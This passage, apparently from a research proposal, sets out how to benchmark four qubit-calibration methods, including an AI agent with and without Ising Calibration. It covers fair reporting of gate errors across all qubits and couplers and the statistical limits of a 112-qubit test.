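The same benchmarking script should then measure the final single-qubit and two-qubit gate errors for all four methods, with gates running both one at a time and many at once. The results must include every qubit and coupler, even those that a method failed to calibrate, because a method could otherwise improve its median error by skipping the most difficult qubits. One way to do this is to set targets in advance, such as one error per 1,000 single-qubit gates and one per 100 two-qubit gates, and report how many qubits and couplers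 meet them.

A test on 112 qubits may be too small to show which of two good methods is better. Suppose the agent with Ising Calibration calibrates five qubits that the agent without it fails on, and the reverse never happens. Two equally good methods would produce such a one-sided result about 6% of the time. Repeating the test on the same chip would help, but a qubit with an unusual defect could cause the same failure in every round, so the laboratory would also need to test several chips.
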